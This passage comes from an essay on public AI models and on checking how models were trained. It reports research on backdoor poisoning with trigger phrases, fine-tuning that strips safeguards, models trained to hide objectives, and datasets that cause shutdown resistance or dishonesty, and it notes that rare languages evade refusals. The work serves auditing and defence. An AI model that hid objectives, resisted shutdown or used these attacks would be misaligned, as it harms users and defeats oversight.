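2. Users of large language models cannot yet do either reliably.
3. Publication also helps attackers, who can use open weights in particular to strip out a model's safeguards.
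4. A developer can neither repair a released model dependably nor take it back.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that even users of a fully transparent model have to trust its developer to a significant degree. They also think openness currently favors people who want to make a model produce harmful answers.

The second premise depends on how costly and random training is and how well someone can hide a backdoor, both of which need separate examination. The other premises concern attackers as well as dishonest developers. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of adversary:

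- a user who attacks the finished model with crafted requests or hidden instructions
- an outsider who plants harmful text where developers will collect it, or circulates a doctored copy of the model
- an employee who sabotages the training
- a developer who deliberately ships a model that works against its users

Opening the source code of ordinary software can help against all four, but the researchers argue that this does not carry over to language models.

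Comparing a model update with a security patch illustrates the fourth premise. A hospital that patches its patient database protects itself, so it has a good reason to install the patch. But suppose someone discovers a way to make a language model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. People who want those instructions will keep the old version, and their victims may never have used the model, so the danger stays the same however many honest users update.

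Open data can help attackers choose their method. Harmful requests are more likely to succeed in languages that are rare in a model's training data, because the model may process the request well enough to answer it but not well enough to detect the harm. Published training data shows which languages those are. Apertus covers many languages, so an attacker would have a long list to choose from.

Publishing training data also creates legal risk. Anyone can search the data for their own copyrighted work or personal details, and finding them proves that the developer used them. Zingg and colleagues expect more of this scrutiny, and perhaps more lawsuits, when a model's users include a government. Developers may respond by training on less data, or by publishing most of it instead of all of it.

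The researchers do not recommend closed models. They say that no level of transparency is always best, and that a model with open weights and an open pipeline but closed data may suit some uses. They also accept that openness makes cheating harder. A dishonest developer who publishes everything has to hide a backdoor from people who can examine the data, code and weights as well as question the model.

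The third premise counts more against public models the more capable they are. Zingg and colleagues say that attacks on open models may not be a major concern at current capabilities, but that the risk could grow as models improve. Public models generally trail the best available models, so an attacker who wants dangerous help would probably download a stronger open model from a company. The premise would matter more for the near-frontier European models that Tarkowski and Sieker want.

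Unlike most people in this debate, these researchers say what would make them reconsider. One development is a practical way to prove how a developer trained a large model, perhaps with hardware that signs a record of the process. Another is a dependable way to repair a model after release. The public could check the signed record only if they had the data, code and weights, so if the hardware method ever works at scale, openness will become more valuable and advocates of public AI will have a better argument.

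### Independence as the main aim

Some of the people behind national models want them mainly for sovereignty. Tarkowski and Sieker define sovereignty as resilience, the ability to keep critical services going under stress, and say that making everything at home is neither realistic nor desirable. Zingg and colleagues divide it into control over existing systems and the capacity to develop new ones, or to buy them without becoming dependent on one side. Open weights give a country much of that control, but not chips, data centres or engineers.

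The argument has these premises:

1. Hospitals, ministries and businesses increasingly depend on models from a few foreign companies.
2. Those companies, or their governments, can cut off access without consulting the people affected.
3. A state that only writes rules for other people's technology acts too late and has little to bargain with.
4. A public developer can train on text whose owners have agreed to its use or have not objected, so public bodies can use the model with a clearer conscience and less legal risk.

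A public model could then be worth building even if it were weaker than its commercial rivals and no easier to verify.

Lokke Moerel, a professor of technology law at Tilburg University who has advised GPT-NL on its legal design, argues for the third premise. In the project's own progress report, she said that a country has to build technology itself or remain dependent, with "no negotiating position", according to Computer Weekly. GPT-NL's paid agreement with the Dutch news publishers offers some support for the fourth premise. Rien van Beemen, who chairs their association, called the deal a precedent that strengthens journalism in the long term. Both speakers have ties to the project, so neither is a neutral judge of it.

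TNO, one of GPT-NL's owners, takes a fairly modest view of independence in its own offices. Under its "Copilot, unless" policy, staff use commercial AI tools by default and GPT-NL when the data is too sensitive. Such a fallback can be weaker than the best models as long as it is good enough when staff need it.

The Apertus leads fit this view less neatly. Sanders and Schneier report that the model's grants of computing time were meant both to develop "trustworthy AI" and to protect Switzerland's digital sovereignty, so verification was a concern from the start. The team also removed more than 2.5 million documents from its training data because their owners objected. But the team's wish to stay out of politics is easier to defend if the aim is independence, because a model can be independent of American companies without being answerable to Swiss voters.

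#### The US export controls of June 2026

The second premise had mostly been a warning until 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

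The controls lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Politicians from across the political spectrum called for European AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel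 Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among them.

This episode is strong evidence that a foreign government can cut off a model overnight. It is weaker evidence for public ownership, because having a copy of the weights would have protected a hospital. The cutoff would not have affected a hospital running Meta's or Alibaba's published weights on its own machines, or one running Apertus.

Ownership may matter more over time, because a downloaded model becomes outdated and the company behind it may not release another. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing weights and says that Europe needs several providers of its own. Singapore shows how hard it is to keep this capacity. AI Singapore trained the earliest SEA-LION models from scratch but has since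 adapted models from Google and Alibaba, and Sanders and Schneier reported that it planned to base a coming version on Apertus. Switzerland also depends on foreign suppliers, since its national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a system with nearly 11,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. A ban on chip exports would not affect the copies of Apertus already in use, but it could delay a successor.

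Countries also want different things from sovereignty. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) finds that Europeans mostly want to protect data, that governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear being cut off. He suggests that countries may really want choice more than control. If so, a country could combine models and chips from several suppliers, and a publicly owned model would be only one of its options.

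This view would be weaker if supply contracts held up through a serious political dispute, if companies kept releasing competitive weights year after year, or if public bodies had a national model and avoided using it. Moerel's related concern is that the Netherlands is good at experiments but reluctant to keep paying for them afterwards.

### Spending the money elsewhere

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute believes Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5, The Decoder reports, and he rejects more investment in European AI as the answer. He would instead secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin draws the opposite conclusion from the shutdown and wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own.

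Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, objects more to Europe racing to catch up than to Europe building its own models. She asks whether closing the gap is worth the cost if European models are only a few percentage points behind. She told Nolan that the fear of being left behind "plays into the hands" of the people developing the technology. She would rather Europe build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries.

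Other critics would spend public money on regulating and auditing the models that people already use. Many American hospitals, for example, rely on their records vendor's AI for discharge summaries. A public model that those hospitals never adopt cannot make their summaries safer, but a legal requirement or a good audit of the vendor's tool might. Tan and colleagues respond to the objection that regulation is a better tool than public investment, though they do not name anyone who holds it. Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for auditing, but they do not propose it as an alternative to public models. Röttger explicitly opposes public investment, but would put the effort into access rather than oversight.

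Tan and colleagues reply that regulation can stop companies from doing harm but cannot guarantee that anyone gets access to a usable model. They also say they want governments to restructure existing AI spending, not take money from other priorities. Tarkowski and Sieker concede more to the critics, writing that money spent on AI can't be spent on anything else and that its assumed benefits remain unproven.

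Auditing also depends on access. A European auditor testing Fable 5 through Anthropic's public service in mid-June 2026 would have lost access to it for 18 days. A regulator with its own copy of a model avoids this problem, whether the model came from a university or a company. Even so, a hospital already using a vendor's tool would probably benefit sooner from an audit of that tool than from a new public model. The critics' case would weaken if foreign companies kept refusing auditors the access they need, or if many hospitals began moving to public models.

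### Where the views part

Evidence can settle some of these disagreements at least in part, while others are about what a public body ought to value.

| Point in dispute | More hopeful | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders confirm how a developer trained a model? | Tan and colleagues: open data and code make claims checkable | Zingg and colleagues: not yet for large models |
| Does the training data show how a model will behave? | Tan and colleagues: outsiders need it to understand behaviour | Zingg and colleagues: there is too much to read, and backdoors can hide in it |
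| Can a record of outcomes verify a narrow model, whoever owns it? | Drexler; Dalrymple and colleagues: a bounded task gives a clear test | Advocates of public control: someone must choose the target and open the records |
| Does training for one field keep a model within it? | Drexler; Aguirre: limits on the task can contain a capable system | Wang, Selbst and colleagues: a fine-tuned general model stays general |
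| Does public control let outsiders inspect a model and stop it? | Schneier and Sanders: voters have a hold over public bodies | Sanders and Schneier: Apertus is largely free of political oversight |
| Can a public model follow the public's values? | Tarkowski and Sieker: yes, under democratic governance | Schneier and Sanders: a public model could be nationalistic |
| Is independence worth the loss in capability and the cost? | Moerel; Rieck: dependence is the greater risk | Röttger: Europe should negotiate for access |

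## Can anyone confirm that a model was trained as its developer says?

For ordinary software, outsiders can often confirm that a program was built as its developer says. A hospital that downloads an open-source database program gets a file of machine code that almost nobody can read. Anyone who doubts that the file came from the published source code can compile the source again under controlled conditions and compare the two files bit by bit. Programmers call this a reproducible build. The check still requires some trust in the compiler and in components that other people wrote. But a developer who secretly adds something to the released file has to expect that somebody will rebuild the program and notice.

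Zingg and colleagues argue that publication deters cheating much less when nobody can run such a test, as is the case for large language models. They list four differences between open-source software and fully transparent models:

- Users can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result, but they cannot do this with a language model.
- Developers can patch a program far more dependably than a language model.
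- A flaw in a program mostly harms whoever runs it, while a language model with its safeguards removed can harm people who never used it.
- Reviewers can trace what a program does to particular lines of code. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training text in the same way.

The last three matter once somebody has found a problem or wants to predict one. The lack of a rebuild test matters earlier, because without that test an outsider can't be sure that the published data and code were used to produce the published weights.

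### Why retraining gives a different model

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Writing ⊕ for addition followed by rounding:

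(100 ⊕ 0.4) ⊕ 0.4 = 100, but 100 ⊕ (0.4 ⊕ 0.4) = 101

Real machines keep more digits, so the discrepancies are smaller, but they still occur. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order.

Training a language model consists largely of computing very long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of this work, splits each sum into many parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and, in a cluster, sometimes the number of machines. Changing the order can change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in the last digit carries forward and grows. Two honest teams that follow the same training procedure therefore end up with different weights.

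Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. That doesn't help an outsider with different equipment, because a run that repeats perfectly on one type of GPU can still give different results on another (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

Few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model anyway. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run the size of the one for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024.

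Users of a fully transparent model can still check that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published, by comparing its hash with the published hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Users can also read the code, search the data for test questions and repeat a small part of the training to see whether they get a similar result. But none of these checks proves that the weights came from training on that data. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government auditor with full access might examine data or code that the developer never used, and then give the model an official approval that people trust more than they should.

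### Proofs and sealed hardware

Researchers have tried to work around the rounding problem since at least 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The developer saves the state of the model at intervals during training. A verifier picks some of these intervals, preferably ones where the weights changed a lot, and recomputes them. The recomputed weights won't match exactly even if the developer is honest, so the verifier accepts differences within a certain tolerance.

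A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance by forging a training record whose errors look like ordinary differences between machines, according to later work described in *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed that the developer give the auditor extra information to cancel out those differences, so that the two can compare results exactly.

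A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could fix its dataset in advance by publishing the dataset's hash, then prove that this dataset produced a particular set of weights. This would let public developers prove what data they trained a model on even when they cannot publish that data, such as a hospital's patient records or GPT-NL's licensed newspapers.

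The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 80,000 steps would take more than two years, and a language model is far larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They also point out that existing systems replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed.

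Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how a model scores on a test instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. Their prototype needed 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second. With a finished version, an outsider could confirm a benchmark score for GPT-NL without getting the weights. But a model trained on undisclosed data could also pass, because the method only tests a claim about behaviour.

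Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers prove how training went for only a sample of steps. The developer first publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the intermediate results. Devices on the cables between the computers record hashes of the traffic, so that the developer can't invent a training run. An auditor then picks the steps that the developer must prove. The researchers expect this to add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and think a working demonstration is possible in about 36 months. That may be optimistic, since they list thirteen open problems and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

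Attested training relies on hardware instead. Some processors have an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When training starts, the processor computes a hash of the code inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Anyone with the published data, code and weights can check them against the hashes in the signed report.

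Attested training shifts trust from the developer to the chip manufacturer. Zingg and colleagues add that users have to trust the sealed area to withstand attacks, and that researchers have so far demonstrated the method only for small models and fine-tuning. Newer Nvidia chips have their own sealed areas, which may soon lift that limit. But the signature for Apertus would then come from an American company, which fits badly with the wish for independence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise a similar concern about international agreements, because a handful of companies own the designs of these chips. They estimate that new hardware designed for verification would take six to ten years.

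### Open-1B: a run that outsiders can repeat exactly

The most complete answer so far is Open-1B, a language model released in September 2026 by Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company building a network for AI computing. Anyone can repeat its training bit for bit, one step at a time. The model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and mathematics.

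First, the team built a software library, RepOps, that adds up every sum in the same order on every supported device, whether a server GPU or an Apple laptop. Chips also differ in how they handle individual numbers. Some round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice, and some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. RepOps makes all devices follow one convention, usually that of the least capable device. Random numbers depend only on a starting value, called the seed, and on the position where the program needs them.

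The training text also has a fixed order. Ordinary software may distribute the text differently when the number of GPUs changes, but Open-1B's text is a single numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows. The seed and the list of source files fully determine this sequence, and adding GPUs changes only which GPU reads which window.

At every step, the cluster recorded a hash of the data, the weights, the gradients (the corrections computed from the data) and the internal state of the optimiser, the procedure that applies those corrections. The team published these hashes along with the full dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To check a step, an auditor loads the state just before it and processes the batches one at a time on a single device, although 48 GPUs originally shared them. The auditor adds up the results in the same order as the cluster did and compares hashes. The hashes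 must match exactly, so a forgery can't pass by falling within a margin of error.

The method makes training much slower. The run took 29.5 days on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Standard PyTorch would have processed text 5.2 times as fast on the same equipment, and 6.8 times as fast on a single machine. These ratios understate the slowdown, because Open-1B did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and the PyTorch version used 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers on both sides, PyTorch was about 12 times as fast on one machine.

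The 8-bit numbers also made the model worse. Its average prediction error ended about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's, or roughly 22% higher perplexity. Donaghy and colleagues also had the resources to train on only a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. These drawbacks hardly matter for a one-billion-weight demonstration, but a fivefold slowdown would turn a two-month run on a national supercomputer into a ten-month one.

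### How much of the run somebody has to replay

Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. Suppose the developer secretly changed k of N steps, and auditors replay s steps chosen at random. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing fine-tuning, give the chance that they replay at least one altered step:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)^k

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n, and the approximation works when k is small compared with N. For Open-1B the formula gives these chances:

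| Steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 (1% of the run) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4,048 (5%) | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 40,479 (50%) | 50% | 99.9% | Practically certain |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who cheated throughout the run but can easily miss one who cheated in a single step. One step may be enough to sabotage the model. Each step in the main phase of Open-1B's training used 1,152 sequences of text, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few documents can plant a backdoor. It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in one step would survive the thousands of steps after it.

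The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the whole record before anyone drew the sample. If a developer knew in advance which steps the auditors would replay, it could run those honestly and cheat on the rest. Xia and colleagues therefore require the developer to seal all the records before the auditor draws the random numbers, ideally from a public source that neither side controls.

Auditors have to replay the entire run to rule out even one altered step. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent people to share this work, each certifying some of the steps. Exact results make the sharing easier because anyone can settle a disagreement between two auditors about a step by replaying it. The team does not report how many steps outsiders have replayed.

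Replaying the training of a model this small takes a manageable amount of computing. At the single-machine speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. Consumer hardware would be slower, but a university with a hundred H100s could replay everything in about nine days.

Checking steps at random takes more computation than the table suggests, because the published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. An auditor who draws step 4,270 has to start at step 4,200 and replay every step in between. Drawing whole stretches of 100 steps would take less, but auditors could then easily miss the alterations if a developer had put them all in one stretch.

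Larger models take far more computing to check. The computing used in training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the 70-billion-weight Apertus took about 1,600 times as much as Open-1B. Replaying all of its training with Gensyn's method would occupy the nearly 11,000 chips of the Swiss national supercomputer for more than four months, so auditors would have to replay only a sample.

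A complete and successful audit would show that the developer used only the disclosed data, in the disclosed order, but not that the data is harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, and Xia and colleagues say they don't address harmful data that the developer has declared. A document that everyone can read may contain a backdoor, and text written by a teacher model may pass on that model's tendencies.

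Even the order of harmless data could be a problem. Zingg and colleagues point out that someone can poison a model by manipulating which texts it sees and when. Open-1B's seed, which the team set to 42, determines the order of its data. Programmers often choose 42, and it gives no reason for suspicion, but a dishonest developer could try many seeds and publish the one that produced the order it wanted. Zingg and colleagues suggest using a public source of random numbers to choose the texts and their order.

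The audit also covers only pretraining, because Open-1B is a base model. A chatbot developer would have to make the later training stages repeatable too, and those matter most for a claim about the model's values.

### Could public models adopt these methods?

Gensyn, the private company that developed Open-1B, has an interest in the result. In December 2025 it began selling a token for payments on its computing network, and it promotes verification as a feature of the network. Donaghy and colleagues also describe the RepOps library as proprietary, so an auditor who uses it to replay a step depends partly on software from the company being audited. The exact match between different kinds of hardware is still strong evidence that the method works, and a public developer could write its own version.

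No one appears to have confirmed this for any public model. Donaghy and colleagues count Apertus among the well-documented models whose training outsiders can't reproduce exactly. The material GeekRadar lists for Prelude doesn't include a hash for every training step.

Prelude's checkpoints allow a rougher test. Someone could load one checkpoint, train it on the published data up to the next, and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. With 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, this might take four or five days on a machine with eight H100s. The test would work only if the checkpoints include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. It would probably detect a very different dataset, but not the addition of a few hundred documents.

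Public developers may also have a faster option than Gensyn's. Much of the slowdown in Open-1B comes from making very different devices produce the same results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making training repeatable on the same kind of hardware added only 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time, in a test with a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s. A public supercomputing centre could train this way and then give outside auditors time on the same machines. Public ownership might help here, because a company has less reason to lend its cluster to people looking for faults. The auditors would still depend on the centre's equipment, and nobody has shown that the slowdown stays this small with thousands of chips. One common way of dividing a large model among chips loses most of its communication speed when it has to be exactly repeatable.

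Training is easiest to check when a hospital hires a contractor to fine-tune an existing model on its discharge summaries. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than pretraining, and the hospital already has the data, so it can audit the work without showing patient records to the public. Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for this situation. The contractor seals a record of every step, and the hospital or its auditor replays some of them. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the researchers reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly. In a 200-step run, ten random checks have a 5% chance of finding a single altered step and a 41% chance of finding at least one if ten were altered, so the hospital would want to check many more than ten steps.

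The researchers also tried checking suspicious steps first, such as those where the error or the weights changed unusually. This worked fairly well against a contractor who secretly changed the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is. The most suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps with a changed learning rate. But it contained only 1 of the 15 steps in which the contractor had skipped the update, and in one comparison, checking the suspicious group first made the audit 38% more expensive than checking at random. A hospital that knows little about how its contractor might cheat is probably better off choosing steps at random.

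For this kind of audit, the hospital needs a base model whose weights it can get and a contract that requires the contractor to keep sealed records and hand them over. It doesn't need a publicly owned model or published data.

Replaying the training also leaves out much of what a hospital would need in an investigation. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a health system that finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them in cases where a model had drafted the visit note. Its safety office has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and who approved its wider use. They propose a log of such events and decisions that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The log can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it, but it would record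 who approved the model's wider use, which replaying the training would not show.

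## Does reading the training data show how a model will behave?

Auditors who replayed every step of a model's training would know exactly which text was used, but they would still have to work out what the model learned from it. Reading the data helps a lot when the dataset is small or the auditor already knows what to look for, but much less when the dataset has trillions of tokens and nobody knows what is wrong.

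### Audits with and without the data

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective, and teams with different kinds of access tried to find out what it was. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of the data, because the successful team also had the weights.

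*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured the value of the data separately. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can misuse this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers collected eight models that such fine-tuning had made harmful and five with ordinary fine-tuning. No single example in the harmful datasets looked bad enough for a content filter to catch. An AI agent then audited every model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

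The middle column below gives the chance that a harmful model scored higher than a harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the share of audits of harmful models that flagged the model when the researchers accepted false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Harmful model scored higher | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
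| A standard safety test | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of these, summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Reading the data worked much better than asking questions because many of these models misbehaved only in special circumstances, such as after a trigger phrase. An agent that had seen the data could often recognise the trigger and build it into a test. But more access did not always help. Letting the agent ask questions as well as read the data lowered the middle figure from 0.849 to 0.788. The last column depends on few cases, since a 1% false-alarm rate here means one audit out of 100.

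Without the data, auditors often fail even when they have the weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An investigating agent that could chat with each model but not see its training data named the right behaviour among ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which collected many samples of the model continuing a piece of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity, which outsiders can use only if they have the weights, did worse than the sampling tool. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

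For some questions the training data hardly matters. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. When the task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internals. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether summaries omit drug allergies more often for patients who used an interpreter probably needs a large number of test notes more than it needs the training data.

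### What outsiders can find by searching

The clearest success for open data among public models was embarrassing for the team behind Soofi S, the Soofi project's German and English model. The model learned from about 27 trillion tokens, and the team published part of this data as a set of practice questions. The set was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard tests. Shortly after the release, outsiders found that it contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions that the team had used to score the model.

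Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm the finding in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. GPQA has no training questions, but its publishers distribute the whole test under the label "train". The team's software selected files by that label, so the test entered the training data. The team removed GPQA from its results and withdrew another group of scores that included GPQA. It also found that the same mistake had let in three other tests, which it had not used for scoring.

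The team had missed the problem in its monitoring. Later in training, the model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, which looked like ordinary progress because other scores were rising too. The practice set made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase. If the team had kept that data private, the inflated score would probably still be in the report.

Outsiders can also look for the source of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the output of the open model OLMo with all of its training data, about 3.2 billion documents. The tool's index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, the tool finds where the phrase would fall in this order. The entries on either side show how much of the phrase occurs anywhere in the data.

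An answer usually contains many such matches, most of them commonplace. For each match, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

rarity score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

A low score means the match is long, unusual or both. OLMoTrace keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. One OLMo answer included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user could open a web page containing the same words. For OLMo's solution to a competition math problem, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data.

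Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also needs identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code and reports that it could no longer find the source of longer passages once someone had renamed the variables. Discharge summaries reword a doctor's notes, so the tool would probably have trouble tracing them too.

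Tracing is even less useful for questions about values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral problems and found little copying overall. Of the tokens that did match the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision. Part of that gap may reflect length, since the decision is shorter than the reasoning. But a hospital that wanted to know why a model softens bad news would learn little from a list of matching phrases.

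Published data also lets outsiders check what a developer filtered out, such as text that could help someone make a weapon. Zingg and colleagues describe filtering as one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public, and a regulator with the data could check whether the developer had filtered carefully. But it is easier to show that the data contains dangerous material than to prove that it doesn't, because the same information can appear in many forms. And someone who knows how the filter works can write harmful text that gets past it.

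### Too much to read, and hard to interpret

People who don't know what to search for in the training data have to read it. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping.

Reading a sample doesn't solve this, because very few documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents worked at every size they tried, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which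 would make large models harder to poison.

Suppose that 250 such documents were among OLMo's 3.2 billion. An auditor who read a million documents chosen at random would have this chance of coming across at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 250 / 3,200,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 7.5%

The auditor would then have to recognise the poisoned text. A program can scan the whole collection, but Zingg and colleagues point out that attackers can disguise such text and that the harmful content need not appear word for word. Even an auditor who found it might not be able to tell who was responsible, because the developer could have collected a page that someone else had poisoned.

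These experiments have limits too. Gibberish is easy to notice and fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another simple backdoor. They did not test models as large as GPT-NL or the bigger version of Apertus, so 250 poisoned documents is not a reliable threshold for those models. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a large dataset is safe because of its size.

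Fine-tuning sets are often small enough to read in full, but people are still bad at predicting what a model will learn from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 sets of about 150 examples each and asked them which of eight behaviours each set would cause, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One set consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

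In 63% of cases, the 21 participants who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the data had caused. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour they had intended, the participants were right 21% of the time and the best AI model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The participants typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset, and the datasets were meant to be surprising, so a careful auditor with ordinary data might do better. Still, developers do miss such effects in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect the company discovered only after deployment.

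Auditors usually face the harder question of whether a dataset will cause any trouble at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in *Alignment Forecasting*. Leading AI models did no better than chance when given only a description and some of the data. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%.

Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster from four pieces of information:

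- how strongly the data seems to push a model towards the failure in question
- how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often that failure appeared in earlier experiments
- how often the model already failed in this way before fine-tuning

The forecasts were right 69.7% of the time on models stronger than those used to develop the forecasting method. A hospital could use such a forecast to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but with this error rate it would be unwise to approve a model based on one. The datasets also had only about a thousand examples each, far fewer than any dataset used in pretraining.

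### Traits that pass through harmless data

Training data can pass on a trait that a reader would not find in the text. Cloud and colleagues, who named this effect subliminal learning, had a teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls.

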